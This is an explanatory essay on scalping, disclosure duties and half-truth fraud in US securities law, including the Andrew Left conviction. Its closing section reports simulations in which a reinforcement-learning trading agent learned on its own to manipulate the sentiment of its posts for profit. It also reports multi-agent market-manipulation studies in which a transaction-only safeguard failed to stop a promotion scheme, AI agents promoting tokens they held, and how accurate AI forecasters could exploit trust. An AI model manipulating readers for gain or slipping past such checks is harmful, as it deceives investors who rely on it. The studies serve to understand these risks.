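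A quick exit is not wrong in itself. If the author publishes a $20 valuation without saying that she plans to buy back after the first sharp drop, she withholds something readers would want to know. If she discloses the plan, they can discount her valuation and have little to complain about. The intermediate case is an author who means to hold but changes her mind when the price plunges. She misled nobody when she published, but she is now profiting from an impression she knows is out of date. Coffee and Mitts argue that closing a position quickly without having disclosed the intention to do so can amount to fraud, and the American prosecution of the short seller Andrew Left concerned similar conduct.

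### The Citrini essay

Citrini's February 2026 essay, which imagined AI causing mass unemployment, is a harder case because it set no price target and stated that it was not a prediction. Citrini said it had not shorted ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, three of the companies named in the essay whose shares fell. However, the essay did not disclose that one co-author's firm was short companies it expected AI to disrupt.

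Nobody has shown how much of the market's fall the essay caused. Fahrutdinov reports that Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, called the essay a trigger for investors who were already worried about geopolitics, tariffs and the effect of AI on software companies. Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day and that the essay "may have played a role" in the Dow's 800-point drop. Bloomberg Law suggested in *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that the dip may have been "partly caused" by the essay.

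Comparing the named companies with similar unnamed ones would help but would not settle the question. Citrini chose companies that seemed vulnerable to AI, so they might have fallen further than others on any day when investors worried about AI.

Under the standard Mitts proposed in 2019, a short seller's report must be accurate and its information must cause the fall in price. That standard is difficult to apply to this essay, because a scenario set in 2028 can't yet be checked for accuracy and, as Krugman noted, the essay contained no actual news. If the essay moved prices, it probably did so by making a familiar worry vivid to many investors on the same morning. A short seller profits from such a fall as much as from one caused by the discovery of a fraud.

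Readers had a chance to judge the argument, but the detailed rebuttals came after prices had fallen. Four days after the essay was published, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a critique by Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. The firm pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that the cost of computing power would limit how fast AI could replace workers. By then, anyone who had closed a short position on the Monday would already have made their profit.

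The co-author's firm may have been sincere. Shorting companies it expected AI to disrupt is consistent with worrying about AI, and if the firm held its positions, it would have been backing its stated view with money. If it bought the shares back during Monday's fall, its situation would be similar to that of the author who exited at $42, except that the firm had never published a valuation to compare with its trades.

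The authors were wrong not to disclose the short positions when they published the essay, whether or not it moved any share price. According to the preface, as reproduced by OODA Loop, the essay's "sole intent" was to model a scenario that others had neglected. Readers who knew that Citrini held AI shares might even have found the essay more convincing, because its authors seemed to be arguing against their own interests. One sentence about the short positions would have corrected that impression.

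## Scalping in United States securities law

American courts have treated scalping as a kind of fraud since 1963, even when the author believed the recommendation. The first cases concerned advisers with paying clients. People who publish research on a website or on X mostly have followers instead, and courts have had to work out why an author should have to disclose her own trading to strangers.

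### Capital Gains Research Bureau

Capital Gains Research Bureau sold a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers at $18 a year. On six occasions between March and November 1960, the firm bought a stock shortly before recommending it for long-term investment. Each time, the price and trading volume rose within a few days, and the firm sold at a profit. It did not tell its subscribers about these trades. The SEC asked a court to make the firm disclose such trades in future.

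The lower courts refused the SEC's request. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids advisers to engage in any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. The judges read those words in their traditional sense, which required an intent to injure clients and an actual loss. The appeals court split five to four. Its majority noted that the SEC had not shown that the six recommendations were unsound, that the reports contained a false figure, or that there was a bribe or a plan to get rid of worthless stock.

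The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). It held that the SEC could get its order without proving intent to injure or actual injury, even if the firm sincerely believed its advice was sound. The Court relied on the history of the Act, including an SEC study from the 1930s. The study had found that advisers themselves worried about financial interests that biased their advice without their noticing, and one leading adviser emphasized "subconscious" motives. An adviser who cannot detect the bias in his own advice cannot assure a client that there is none, but if he reveals the interest, the client can at least allow for it.

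The decision allowed courts to order "full and frank disclosure" of the trading but did not ban it. The SEC had requested an order that covered purchases shortly before a recommendation and the intent to sell shortly afterwards, short sales and the plan to buy the shares back, and trades in puts and calls. The idea that an author should disclose a planned exit from a position is therefore more than sixty years old.

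### Publishers who are not advisers

The *Capital Gains* rule applies only to investment advisers, and in 1985 the Supreme Court decided that many newsletter publishers are not advisers. The case concerned Christopher Lowe, who ran a registered advisory firm. After courts convicted him of offences that included taking a client's money, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud on a client, and stealing from a bank, the SEC revoked the firm's registration in 1981 and barred him from working with any adviser. He kept publishing newsletters, the largest of which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

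The 1940 Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe, and five justices held that his newsletters qualified. The newsletters were sold to the general public and did not tailor advice to any subscriber's portfolio. The five justices read "bona fide" as "genuine" and applied it to the publication, not to its owner's past. They also accepted that the newsletters' circulation was regular, although one advertised as twice-monthly had published only eight issues in fifteen months. Three other justices agreed with the result but based it on freedom of speech, a question the majority avoided.

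Two facts limit how far a publisher who trades can rely on *Lowe*. First, Lowe did not contest a lower court's ruling that he could not give subscribers individual advice by telephone, so a publisher who answers customers' questions about their own holdings may still be an adviser. Second, there was no evidence that Lowe had traded in anything he wrote about, and the majority gave the "completely disinterested" content of his newsletters as one reason for its decision. A newsletter whose owner buys before each issue and sells after it would be hard to call disinterested. *Capital Gains* does not settle whether such an owner is an adviser, because the firm in that case had registered as one.

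If a publisher does fall outside the 1940 Act, the government has to rely on the general ban on securities fraud.

### What the government must prove under Rule 10b-5

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, applies to everyone, whether or not they have clients. It prohibits schemes to defraud, false statements of material fact, and practices that operate as a fraud. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if that makes the speaker's other statements misleading.

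The burden of proof depends on who brings the case.

| Element | SEC lawsuit | Criminal case | Investor's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive statement, omission or conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Materiality: a reasonable investor would consider the fact important | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scienter: a guilty state of mind | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness | Wilful violation | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
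| Connection with a purchase or sale of securities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investor relied on the deception and lost money because of it | No | No | Yes |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |

The scienter requirement is the largest difference from *Capital Gains*, where the adviser's good faith did not matter. An author who carelessly fails to disclose a position may have broken an adviser's duty but has probably not committed fraud under Rule 10b-5. But the government does not have to find a reader who lost money, which helps prosecutors a great deal because it is hard to tell how much of a price movement an article caused.

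### Where a duty to disclose comes from

Silence alone is usually not fraud. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a worker at a financial printing firm had identified takeover targets from documents the firm handled and bought their shares. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a trader who says nothing commits fraud only if he has a duty to speak, which arises from a relationship of trust, not from knowing more than the other party to the trade.

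Someone who sells stock picks may owe paying subscribers a duty of disclosure. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal court in Illinois considered the case of Yun Soo Oh Park, a stock picker known online as Tokyo Joe. Subscribers paid for his picks by email and for access to a chat room. The SEC alleged that he bought shares before recommending them and sold while his subscribers were buying. Park argued that he was a publisher, like the defendant in *Lowe v. SEC*, and owed his readers nothing. The court refused to dismiss the case because the individual advice he allegedly gave could make him an adviser, and his dealings with subscribers could support a duty to disclose. Park later settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

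In *Zweig v. Hearst Corp.* (1979), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a financial columnist should have told readers about his own stake in a company he praised. He had bought shares in the small company at a discount before the column ran, and he sold some of them after the price rose. Newspaper readers have a weaker claim to an author's loyalty than subscribers to a stock-picking service, and the Supreme Court's *Chiarella* decision the next year based the duty to disclose on relationships of trust. It is not obvious how a columnist's duty to thousands of strangers fits with that rule.

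The half-truth doctrine avoids this difficulty because the duty comes from what the author has already said. Nobody has to announce a trading plan, but a person who speaks about a subject must include any facts needed to keep the words from misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake commits a pure omission if he says nothing to his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

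To apply this distinction to a short seller, suppose she publishes a list of a company's unpaid debts and says nothing about her own trading. That looks like a pure omission, at least if nothing in the article suggests that she is neutral. But if she writes "I am short because this share is worth $20" after placing an order to buy the shares back at $42, she has raised the subject of her own trading and left out the most important fact, which is her order.

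In *SEC v. Gallagher* (2023), a federal court in New York applied this reasoning to a man with no clients. According to the SEC, Steven Gallagher used Twitter to urge a large following to buy cheap, thinly traded shares while secretly selling his own. The court refused to dismiss the case. On the facts alleged, his encouragement was a half-truth, because his followers did not know that he was selling or planned to sell. Like *Park*, this was a ruling on whether the SEC's accusations would amount to fraud if true. But here a recommendation to the general public was enough, without a subscription or any other special relationship.

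In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can be a misleading half-truth if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, a company might say it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Because price targets are opinions, *Omnicare* became important when the government prosecuted a well-known American short seller.

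### United States v. Left

Andrew Left founded Citron Research, which published reports and social media posts about companies whose shares he considered badly mispriced, and he often appeared on business television. In July 2024, prosecutors charged him with one count of taking part in a securities fraud scheme, 17 counts of securities fraud and one count of lying to federal investigators, according to the Justice Department's 2025 case summary, *United States v. Andrew Left*. The SEC brought a civil case over the same conduct, and a judge allowed it to proceed in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Andrew Left Loses Bid to Toss Out SEC Fraud Case* (2025).

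In July 2025, the court rejected a motion to dismiss the criminal indictment. Shortly before the trial, the judge dismissed the false-statement charge because prosecutors had charged Left in California over statements he had allegedly made in Florida, according to Law360's *USA v. Left*. The fraud charges went to a 15-day trial in Los Angeles, and on 1 June 2026 the jury convicted him on 13 of the 17 remaining counts: the scheme count and 12 counts of securities fraud.

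Prosecutors said Left routinely chose a company popular with amateur investors and built up a position, often with cheap options that expired within five days. Before publishing his target price, he also placed limit orders, which are instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a set level. These orders would close his position, often at prices far from the target. The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* put his profit at more than $21 million.

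The limit orders are important because Left placed them before publication. An author who exits a position early can normally say she was surprised or changed her mind, but that is much harder to believe if she arranged the exit in advance. The orders were evidence of what Left intended when he published, which is what the scienter requirement concerns.

Prosecutors did not need to show that Andrew Left's research was wrong. *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, notes that regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraud. It calls the verdict the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller that focused on his trading instead of the substance of his research. Farmland Partners, by contrast, had sued David Quinton Matthews over what he wrote about the company.

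The Justice Department did allege that Left made false statements as well as misleading ones. Some witnesses also criticised his research. The first, the chief executive of a cannabis company, told the jury that Left's report on his company was inaccurate, Law360 reported. But the alleged deceptions at the centre of the case concerned what Left had bought, when he planned to sell, whether he believed his own price targets, and whether he was independent. Prosecutors said that he hid payments between Citron and a hedge fund with fabricated invoices and transfers through a third party, and that he sometimes published other people's analysis as his own.

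A former SEC economist testified that Left's tweets had a statistically significant effect on share prices. Such evidence helps prove materiality, because prices would hardly have moved if investors had thought his views unimportant. It also helps show that he profited from readers' reactions and not merely from good timing.

The jury acquitted Left on four counts, each about trades in a single company. The split verdict suggests that the jurors did not regard every charged trade as fraud, but juries do not give reasons, so other short sellers can't tell from the verdict what made the difference.

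### The Nvidia trade

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, used a trade in the chipmaker Nvidia as its example in *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. In November 2018, Left wrote to a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and asked for a thesis on why Nvidia was oversold, meaning its price had fallen too far. He suggested assembling the best ideas from other analysts' recent notes. Later that morning, he took positions in Nvidia, including call options expiring in three days.

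Left then tweeted that "Citron buys $NVDA" and "We see $165 before we see $120," when Nvidia was trading at about $143.64. Major news outlets reported the tweet. Less than two hours after posting it, he had sold everything he had bought beforehand, with the shares at $150 to $151, for a profit of at least $960,000.

| Moment | Nvidia share price |
|---|---|
| Tweet | About $143.64 |
| Left sells | $150 to $151 |
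| Close that day | $154 |
| Next day | $144 |
| Target in the tweet | $165 |

The target was $21.36, or about 15%, above $143.64. Left sold after the price had risen roughly $6.40 to $7.40, about a third of the way to the target. To earn $960,000 from that rise with ordinary shares, he would have needed to buy about 130,000 to 150,000 of them for around $20 million. Options can produce the same profit from a much smaller outlay, but these had to pay off within three days, so they would have been of little use to a buyer who expected Nvidia to recover gradually over several months.

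A follower who bought from Left at $151 and still held the shares the next day had lost $7 a share. Someone who bought right after the tweet at $143.64 had roughly broken even. A few followers did better than Left, because the price kept rising after he sold. The harm therefore varied a lot with timing, which would complicate an investor's lawsuit but did not matter in the criminal case.

It is hard to find a false sentence in the tweet. Citron had bought Nvidia. The second sentence was a forecast of which of two prices the share would reach first, and selling at $150 does not contradict it. An investor can believe that a share will reach $165 and still sell earlier for a quick profit, especially with options about to expire.

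The tweet and the message that preceded it together make the trade look bad. Left asked for a thesis after proposing to make fast money, so the wish to trade seems to have come before the analysis. He told readers that Citron was buying, which invited them to treat his purchase as evidence for the $165 target. They would have drawn a different conclusion if they had known that he meant to sell that same morning. The tweet was a half-truth under the reasoning in *Gallagher* if he already meant to do so when he posted it, but not if he decided to sell only after seeing the price jump.

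Another of the prosecution's examples involves an allegedly false statement rather than a half-truth. After calling a company a "fraud" on CNBC, Left said that he had covered only a "small size" of his position. According to prosecutors, he had closed most of it earlier that day.

### The defence

Left testified that he believed everything he wrote, according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. His lawyers had argued in January 2025 that he never published false information about any public company. This would be a strong defense against a charge of lying about companies, but it is weaker against the charges he faced, because the CNBC statement was about his own trades and a half-truth does not have to contain a falsehood.

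Left had a better defence in Citron's disclaimer, which told readers that Citron might trade at any time. Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial, described the dispute in Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. The defence said that the disclaimer covered quick exits and that Left had no duty to update his readers. Prosecutors replied that he had written "may" when he knew he would trade. The jury asked for more information about the disclaimer during the trial, so at least some jurors seem to have taken the argument seriously.

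A disclosure that the author may sell at any time gives readers some warning, and they can discount the recommendation. But "may" also describes an author who intends to hold for two years and wants to keep her options open, so it does not help readers tell her apart from one who has already entered the order to sell. If an author already plans to sell, warning readers only that she might is close to a half-truth. The defence is right, though, that an author who had not decided could truthfully say "may", and it is difficult to prove what someone had decided without records such as limit orders.

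Left's lawyers also called the prosecution an "absurd" and unprecedented attempt to criminalise free speech. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, so this argument works only if the tweets were not fraudulent, in which case he doesn't need it. The argument has more force if courts define half-truths broadly, because almost any article omits something about its author's finances, and a vague rule could deter people from publishing accurate criticism of companies. In Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, said the verdict would "scare them into silence". This would be a loss, because later events confirm about a third of short sellers' allegations.

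The most promising ground for an appeal is probably the judge's instruction to the jury on half-truths, of which there are two accounts. Institutional Investor reported that Judge Virginia Phillips noted that Left had engaged in half-truths by not stating his plan to cover. The short seller Carson Block told the same magazine that the judge asked jurors to consider whether Left should have disclosed his intention to close positions when he tweeted. An appeals court would look at the exact words, because a judge who tells jurors that the defendant spoke half-truths has decided a central question that the jury should decide.

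Block objects even to his own, milder version of the instruction, which he traces to *Omnicare*. That case concerned a company's registration statement, the document a company files when it sells securities to the public. He says Citron is not such a company and owes no special duty to people who read about finance on Twitter.

Block describes *Omnicare* correctly, but this does little for his argument, because Rule 10b-5 has its own ban on misleading omissions, which applies to anyone who makes a statement in connection with securities trading. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Los Angeles, extended *Omnicare*'s reasoning on opinions to Rule 10b-5 cases. Liability for a half-truth does not require a special duty to the listener, since the duty arises from speaking. Block would do better to argue about the content of the opinion. The test under *Omnicare* is what a reasonable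 investor would expect to lie behind a statement. It is easier to argue that an investor expects a legal opinion to rest on legal advice than that a reader of "We see $165" expects the author to hold until $165, particularly if short sellers often exit within hours and experienced readers know it.

### After the verdict

After the verdict, Left's lawyers asked for a mistrial because the jury's verdict form still listed the dismissed false-statement charge, according to Hoodline's *Andrew Left Convicted in Los Angeles, Mistrial Motion Filed* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. Judge Phillips said she would rule on the request. The error matters only if it affected the verdict on the other counts, for instance by making jurors think Left was less honest.

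Judge Phillips scheduled sentencing for 31 August 2026. The maximum sentence is 25 years in prison for the scheme count and 20 years for each of the other counts, though judges seldom come close to it. Left said the day after the verdict that he would appeal, as Semafor's *Short seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction* reported. He could not appeal until the court sentenced him, which it had not done as of 25 August.

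### The Fifth Circuit case

Federal prosecutors in Texas had already tried a similar theory in December 2022, when they charged eight men who promoted shares on Twitter and in Discord chat rooms, and alleged about $114 million in profits. According to the indictment, the men bought shares, encouraged followers to buy, and sold to them while hiding their intention to sell. A trial judge dismissed the case, *United States v. Constantinescu*, in March 2024. He reasoned that federal fraud law protects property, and that misleading followers about the traders' plans deprived them of information rather than property, since they paid the market price and received the shares.

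This objection is more fundamental than Left's disclaimer. If it were right, a scalper could lie openly about his plans and escape a fraud charge so long as he told the truth about the company. But in October 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, revived the prosecution. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026) reports that two lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell see this decision and Left's conviction as part of an effort to apply traditional fraud law to markets that online personalities influence. The Supreme Court had also weakened the property objection in May 2025, when it held in *Kousisis v. United States* that a person who uses a material lie to get someone to hand over money can be guilty of fraud even without meaning to leave the victim poorer.

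The two cases differ in ways that favour Left. The Texas promoters allegedly worked together and told followers they were holding shares that they were selling, which is closer to an ordinary lie than "Citron buys $NVDA". Left also published research on companies, some of which did turn out to have problems, whereas the Texas charges describe promotion for its own sake. The Fifth Circuit decided only that prosecutors could take their accusations to trial, while a jury in Los Angeles has heard the evidence against Left and convicted him on most counts. The Fifth Circuit's ruling does not bind courts outside its circuit, and the jury's verdict does not bind any other court.

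### Publishing first and trading afterwards

An author may still legally take a position, publish honest research and profit when the price moves. No court in these cases has set a minimum holding period, and she may sell within the hour. The legal risk comes from misleading readers about how she intends to trade.

The author in the earlier example shorts a share at $50, publishes a valuation of $20 and buys back at $42 a few hours later. To stay safely within the law, she must believe the valuation and have a basis for it. She should disclose that she is short, and if she has already decided to buy back after the first sharp fall, she should say that she will, not that she may. If she presents herself as independent, she should also disclose anyone who is paying her or trading alongside her by arrangement. If readers are also her clients, the duty is stricter, because under *Capital Gains*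 good faith does not excuse a failure to disclose.

If she meant to hold her short position and the fall surprised her, she can probably buy back without telling anyone, since a later change of mind does not make the original statement misleading. She should keep records of what she planned, because a preset order to buy at $42 would contradict that explanation. If a television interviewer asks that evening whether she is still short, she can decline to answer, but she can't claim a position she no longer has.

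If Left had followed these rules in 2018, and if prosecutors are right about his plan, he would have disclosed in his tweet that Citron had bought Nvidia options expiring in three days and intended to sell them that morning. He could still have named $165, and followers who found his reasons convincing could still have bought the shares. But they would have learned very little from his own purchase, and he would probably have made less than $960,000.

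## AI agents that publish and hold a financial stake

Andrew Left chose his own trades and wrote his own tweets, and prosecutors used his messages and limit orders to show what he had planned. A computer program can also trade and post, but it may have no plan for prosecutors to find. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) tested whether such a program would learn to manipulate its readers if its only goal was profit.

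### A trading program that also posts

Byrd built a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for shares in eight companies and one index fund. Two programs traded alongside the replayed orders, and their trades could move the price.

The first program, the trader, used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. About every 30 seconds it received data on its holdings and open orders, along with 20 snapshots of the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price. It then output the number of shares to buy or sell and the tone of its next social media post, on a scale from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). Its reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action.

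A small language model turned the chosen tone and the latest orders into a post. The second program, the reader, sampled the posts about once a minute, classed each as positive, neutral or negative, and bought or sold depending on whether the posts were more positive or negative overall. If the trader owned 1,000 shares and posted enthusiastically, the reader might buy and push the price up, and the trader could then sell for more.

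Byrd ran 180 trials in which the trader could not post and 180 in which it could, each covering an hour of trading. These are the averages across the nine securities:

| | Without posts | With posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's profit | $533 | $803 |
| Reader's profit | −$17 | −$20 |

The trader's average profit rose by about 50%, and it rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd found that the trader had learned to increase its reward by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. Nobody instructed it to do this, and it had no information about what its two outputs meant. It learned the same way as the forecaster that drifts towards 100%. Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that reinforcement-learning algorithms in other simulated markets also find ways to collude and even manipulate prices.

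The size of Byrd's effect is uncertain. Profits varied so much between trials that, if the trials were independent, the $270 difference would have a standard error of about $200. Byrd also measured the effect only on the hours of data that the trader had trained on. When the trader worked alone on a half-hour it had not trained on, it made about $20, compared with more than $500 on an hour from its training data.

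The source of the extra money is also unclear, since the reader lost only about $2 more when the trader could post. Most of the $270 presumably came from trades with the replayed orders, which, unlike real traders, can't adapt when somebody moves the price. Byrd did not run a test with posts in random tones, which would show whether the trader's choice of tone made the difference.

Byrd's reader never learned to distrust a source, although economic theory predicts that readers will discount claims they cannot check. Byrd suggests replacing it with a reader that learns, to find out how much manipulation would make it ignore the posts. The language models were also small, with one billion and three billion parameters, but that probably mattered less because the reader responded only to a post's tone, not its argument.

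### Simulations with stronger language models

Stronger language models might be more sceptical readers, but the evidence is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people did. By contrast, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which every trader received the same misleading commentary. When all the traders were language models, the gap between the asset's price and its true value grew to five to seven times its baseline.

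One possible explanation is that the commentary discredited the information the traders used for their valuations. A model that resists following a crowd may still accept an argument that its own figures are wrong. Short sellers make such arguments in their reports, so the second experiment is probably closer to the situation of an author who publishes research. But the researchers wrote the commentary themselves, and no agent gained from it.

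*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 100 to 2,000 agents that exchanged messages and traded for 30 days, with a small share told to manipulate the market. A run counted as a collapse if the harmful messages spread widely and either the price moved far from its proper level or trading became very difficult. Half the runs collapsed when manipulators made up about 4.7% of a group of 100 (roughly five agents) or 2.2% of a group of 2,000 (44 agents).

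Zhang and colleagues also varied how the agents in their simulation influenced one another. When messages reached more agents, a smaller share of manipulators was enough to cause a collapse. Making each agent more inclined to follow what it heard barely changed the share needed.

In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found that a safeguard that checked agents' transactions one at a time, and did not check their messages, blocked some requests but did not stop a promotion scheme. The researchers assigned the manipulative roles in both this study and *WolfSociety*, so the results show what such schemes can do when someone orders them, not whether a capable language model would invent one to earn more money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, reports that no study it reviewed records agents from different firms coordinating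 in a live market.

### Terminal of Truths and aixbt

Terminal of Truths, also known as Truth Terminal, is a language model with an account on X. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, built it. In October 2024 an anonymous user created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, and the account began to promote it. Supporters sent GOAT to the agent's wallet, so the agent was then promoting a token it held.

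The model wrote the posts, but Ayrey had chosen its training material and ran the account. A program cannot own property, so in practice the GOAT tokens belonged to whoever controlled the wallet.

The posts probably affected the price. GOAT had no earnings or product, so its value depended almost entirely on attention, and the account was the main reason to pay attention to it. But journalists and other traders also spread the story, and tokens linked to other AI agents rose during the same months, so the posts' share of the rise is unknown.

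Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) calculated in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* that GOAT's holders, across 287,946 wallets, were $24.1 million ahead in total by February 2026. But 54% of the wallets had lost money and only 36% had gained, and the top 1% of the winners took 78% of the gains.

The agent aixbt posts market commentary based on social media and blockchain data. It has its own token, AIXBT, which had 421,080 holders in November 2025. The agent's wallet contained only $3,393 at the time, so the token's holders, including any developers who had kept some, had almost all of the stake. They gain when the agent becomes more popular, and a bold prediction can attract attention even if it later proves wrong.

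Outsiders can see what aixbt posts but not how much its developers select or edit. It is also hard to tell whether its posts move the prices of the tokens it discusses. Because aixbt follows social media, it will tend to mention tokens that people are already buying, and their prices may keep rising even without its posts. Its operator could test this by delaying a random half of the posts by an hour and comparing token prices during that hour between the delayed posts and the rest.

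### Who gained from agent tokens

Terminal of Truths and aixbt were part of a much larger boom. Yu and colleagues surveyed agents in decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run on public blockchains without a bank or broker. Of the ten prominent projects they examined in detail, only three actively traded with pooled funds. Even where a project's wallet was public, they could not verify whether a program or a person had started a given trade. Developers of ElizaOS, one of the two main software frameworks for such agents, told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

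If people made many of the decisions, the description "AI agent" was partly a way to sell tokens. Some projects also had a direct stake in people believing it. The flagship agent on ElizaOS, first called ai16z, held its own token as one of its three largest holdings, so making the agent look impressive also raised the value of its treasury.

Yu and colleagues then followed the money in 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, whose tokens had passed through 925,323 wallets:

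| Group | Result at the latest count |
|---|---|
| The projects' treasuries | $34.3 million ahead |
| All token holders together | $191.7 million behind |
| Top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590) | $1.81 billion ahead |
| Wallets that lost money | 575,246, or 62% |

Gains came to about $2.2 billion and losses to about $2.4 billion, for a net loss of $191.7 million. The top 1% took 81.4% of all gains. Agent tokens fell by an average of 93% from their peaks, while SOL, the main currency of the Solana blockchain, fell 54% from peak to trough.

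The study measured balances and prices but not posts, so these losses do not show that the agents persuaded their followers to make bad investments. Most of the tokens peaked within a few weeks of one another around the start of 2025, which suggests that general excitement about AI mattered more than what any one agent published. A treasury could also profit while its token holders lost, because the two usually owned different assets.

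The method may understate what insiders earned. Yu, Sui and Zhao inferred trades from daily changes in each wallet's balance, so a founder who received free tokens is counted as a buyer who paid that day's price. Their conclusion that the losses reflect an immature market rather than deliberate design is reasonable on this evidence, but all three have ties to companies with an interest in that market. Yu and Sui are at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao is at Ava Labs, which develops blockchain software.

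### How well AI forecasters do

AI forecasting firms depend on their reputation for accuracy much more than the promoters of a joke token do. The firms' record improved quickly in 2026. The autumn Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it has no final result yet.

The autumn contests that have finished are mostly two-week rounds of MiniBench, a series for bots that Metaculus also runs. The four rounds that began in September and October had four different winners. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, says it placed first of 203 entrants, then fifth of 234, seventh of 304 and 17th of 407. Luck has a large effect on results over two weeks of questions, and these rounds do not compare bots with people.

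The most recent comparisons with people are from the summer. A bot called laertes won the summer Metaculus Cup, and FutureSearch's bot finished ahead of all but two of the human entrants. Metaculus also compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

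| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Many of the people who judge how well these systems forecast have a stake in the conclusion. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that AI forecasters are now close to the best human forecasters, and discloses that he works with Preseen, which makes an AI forecaster. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells predictions by superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), disputes that AI has caught up with them. The Forecasting Research Institute supports de Neufville's view in *AI models have likely reached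 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, using its own benchmark.

### Firms that forecast and trade

At least two of these firms, FutureSearch and Preseen, publish forecasts and also trade, or say they do. FutureSearch published a set of share rankings in August 2025, partly behind a paywall. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, said in an interview that the company had also made hundreds of trades on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and listed them on its website (edited transcript in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Preseen publishes answers to users' questions, and its founder claims in Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that its AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

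FutureSearch builds the forecaster, decides which forecasts to publish and holds the positions, roles that are often separate. Schwarz said the company picks markets about once a week, favouring heavily traded geopolitical questions. A forecast can change the price of a bet on whether a war ends, though it will rarely change the outcome. A firm that bought before the forecast was published could then sell at the new price.

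Neither source accuses FutureSearch or Preseen of doing this, and Schwarz's account gives some reason to doubt that it would make money easily. He said the company's trading profits fluctuate wildly, and that most AI systems that make money on Polymarket do so in other ways, such as reacting first to news. A list of past trades shows readers where the firm has had a financial interest, but not what it plans to do after its next forecast.

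Prices may well respond to good AI forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that the system was slightly less accurate than prices in busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. A sensible trader should therefore adjust a price towards the AI's forecast even if the AI has been less accurate than the market. The AI's owner would profit from that adjustment by buying before other traders made it.

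### Why a better record brings more influence

Suppose a reader's own probability estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points, and so are a forecaster's. If their errors are unrelated, the reader's best estimate is the average of the two, so a 10-point exaggeration by the forecaster moves the reader by 5 points. If the forecaster improves until its typical error is 10 points, the reader should give its forecast 80% of the weight. The same exaggeration then moves the reader by 8 points.

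A distortion is therefore more effective when the firm's forecasts are usually accurate. A firm can earn its reputation on questions that no forecast could affect, and readers may then trust it on questions where their reactions affect the outcome.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of human experts and the Metaculus community. When people act on such a comparison, the three firms gain some influence, including over questions on which they might trade.

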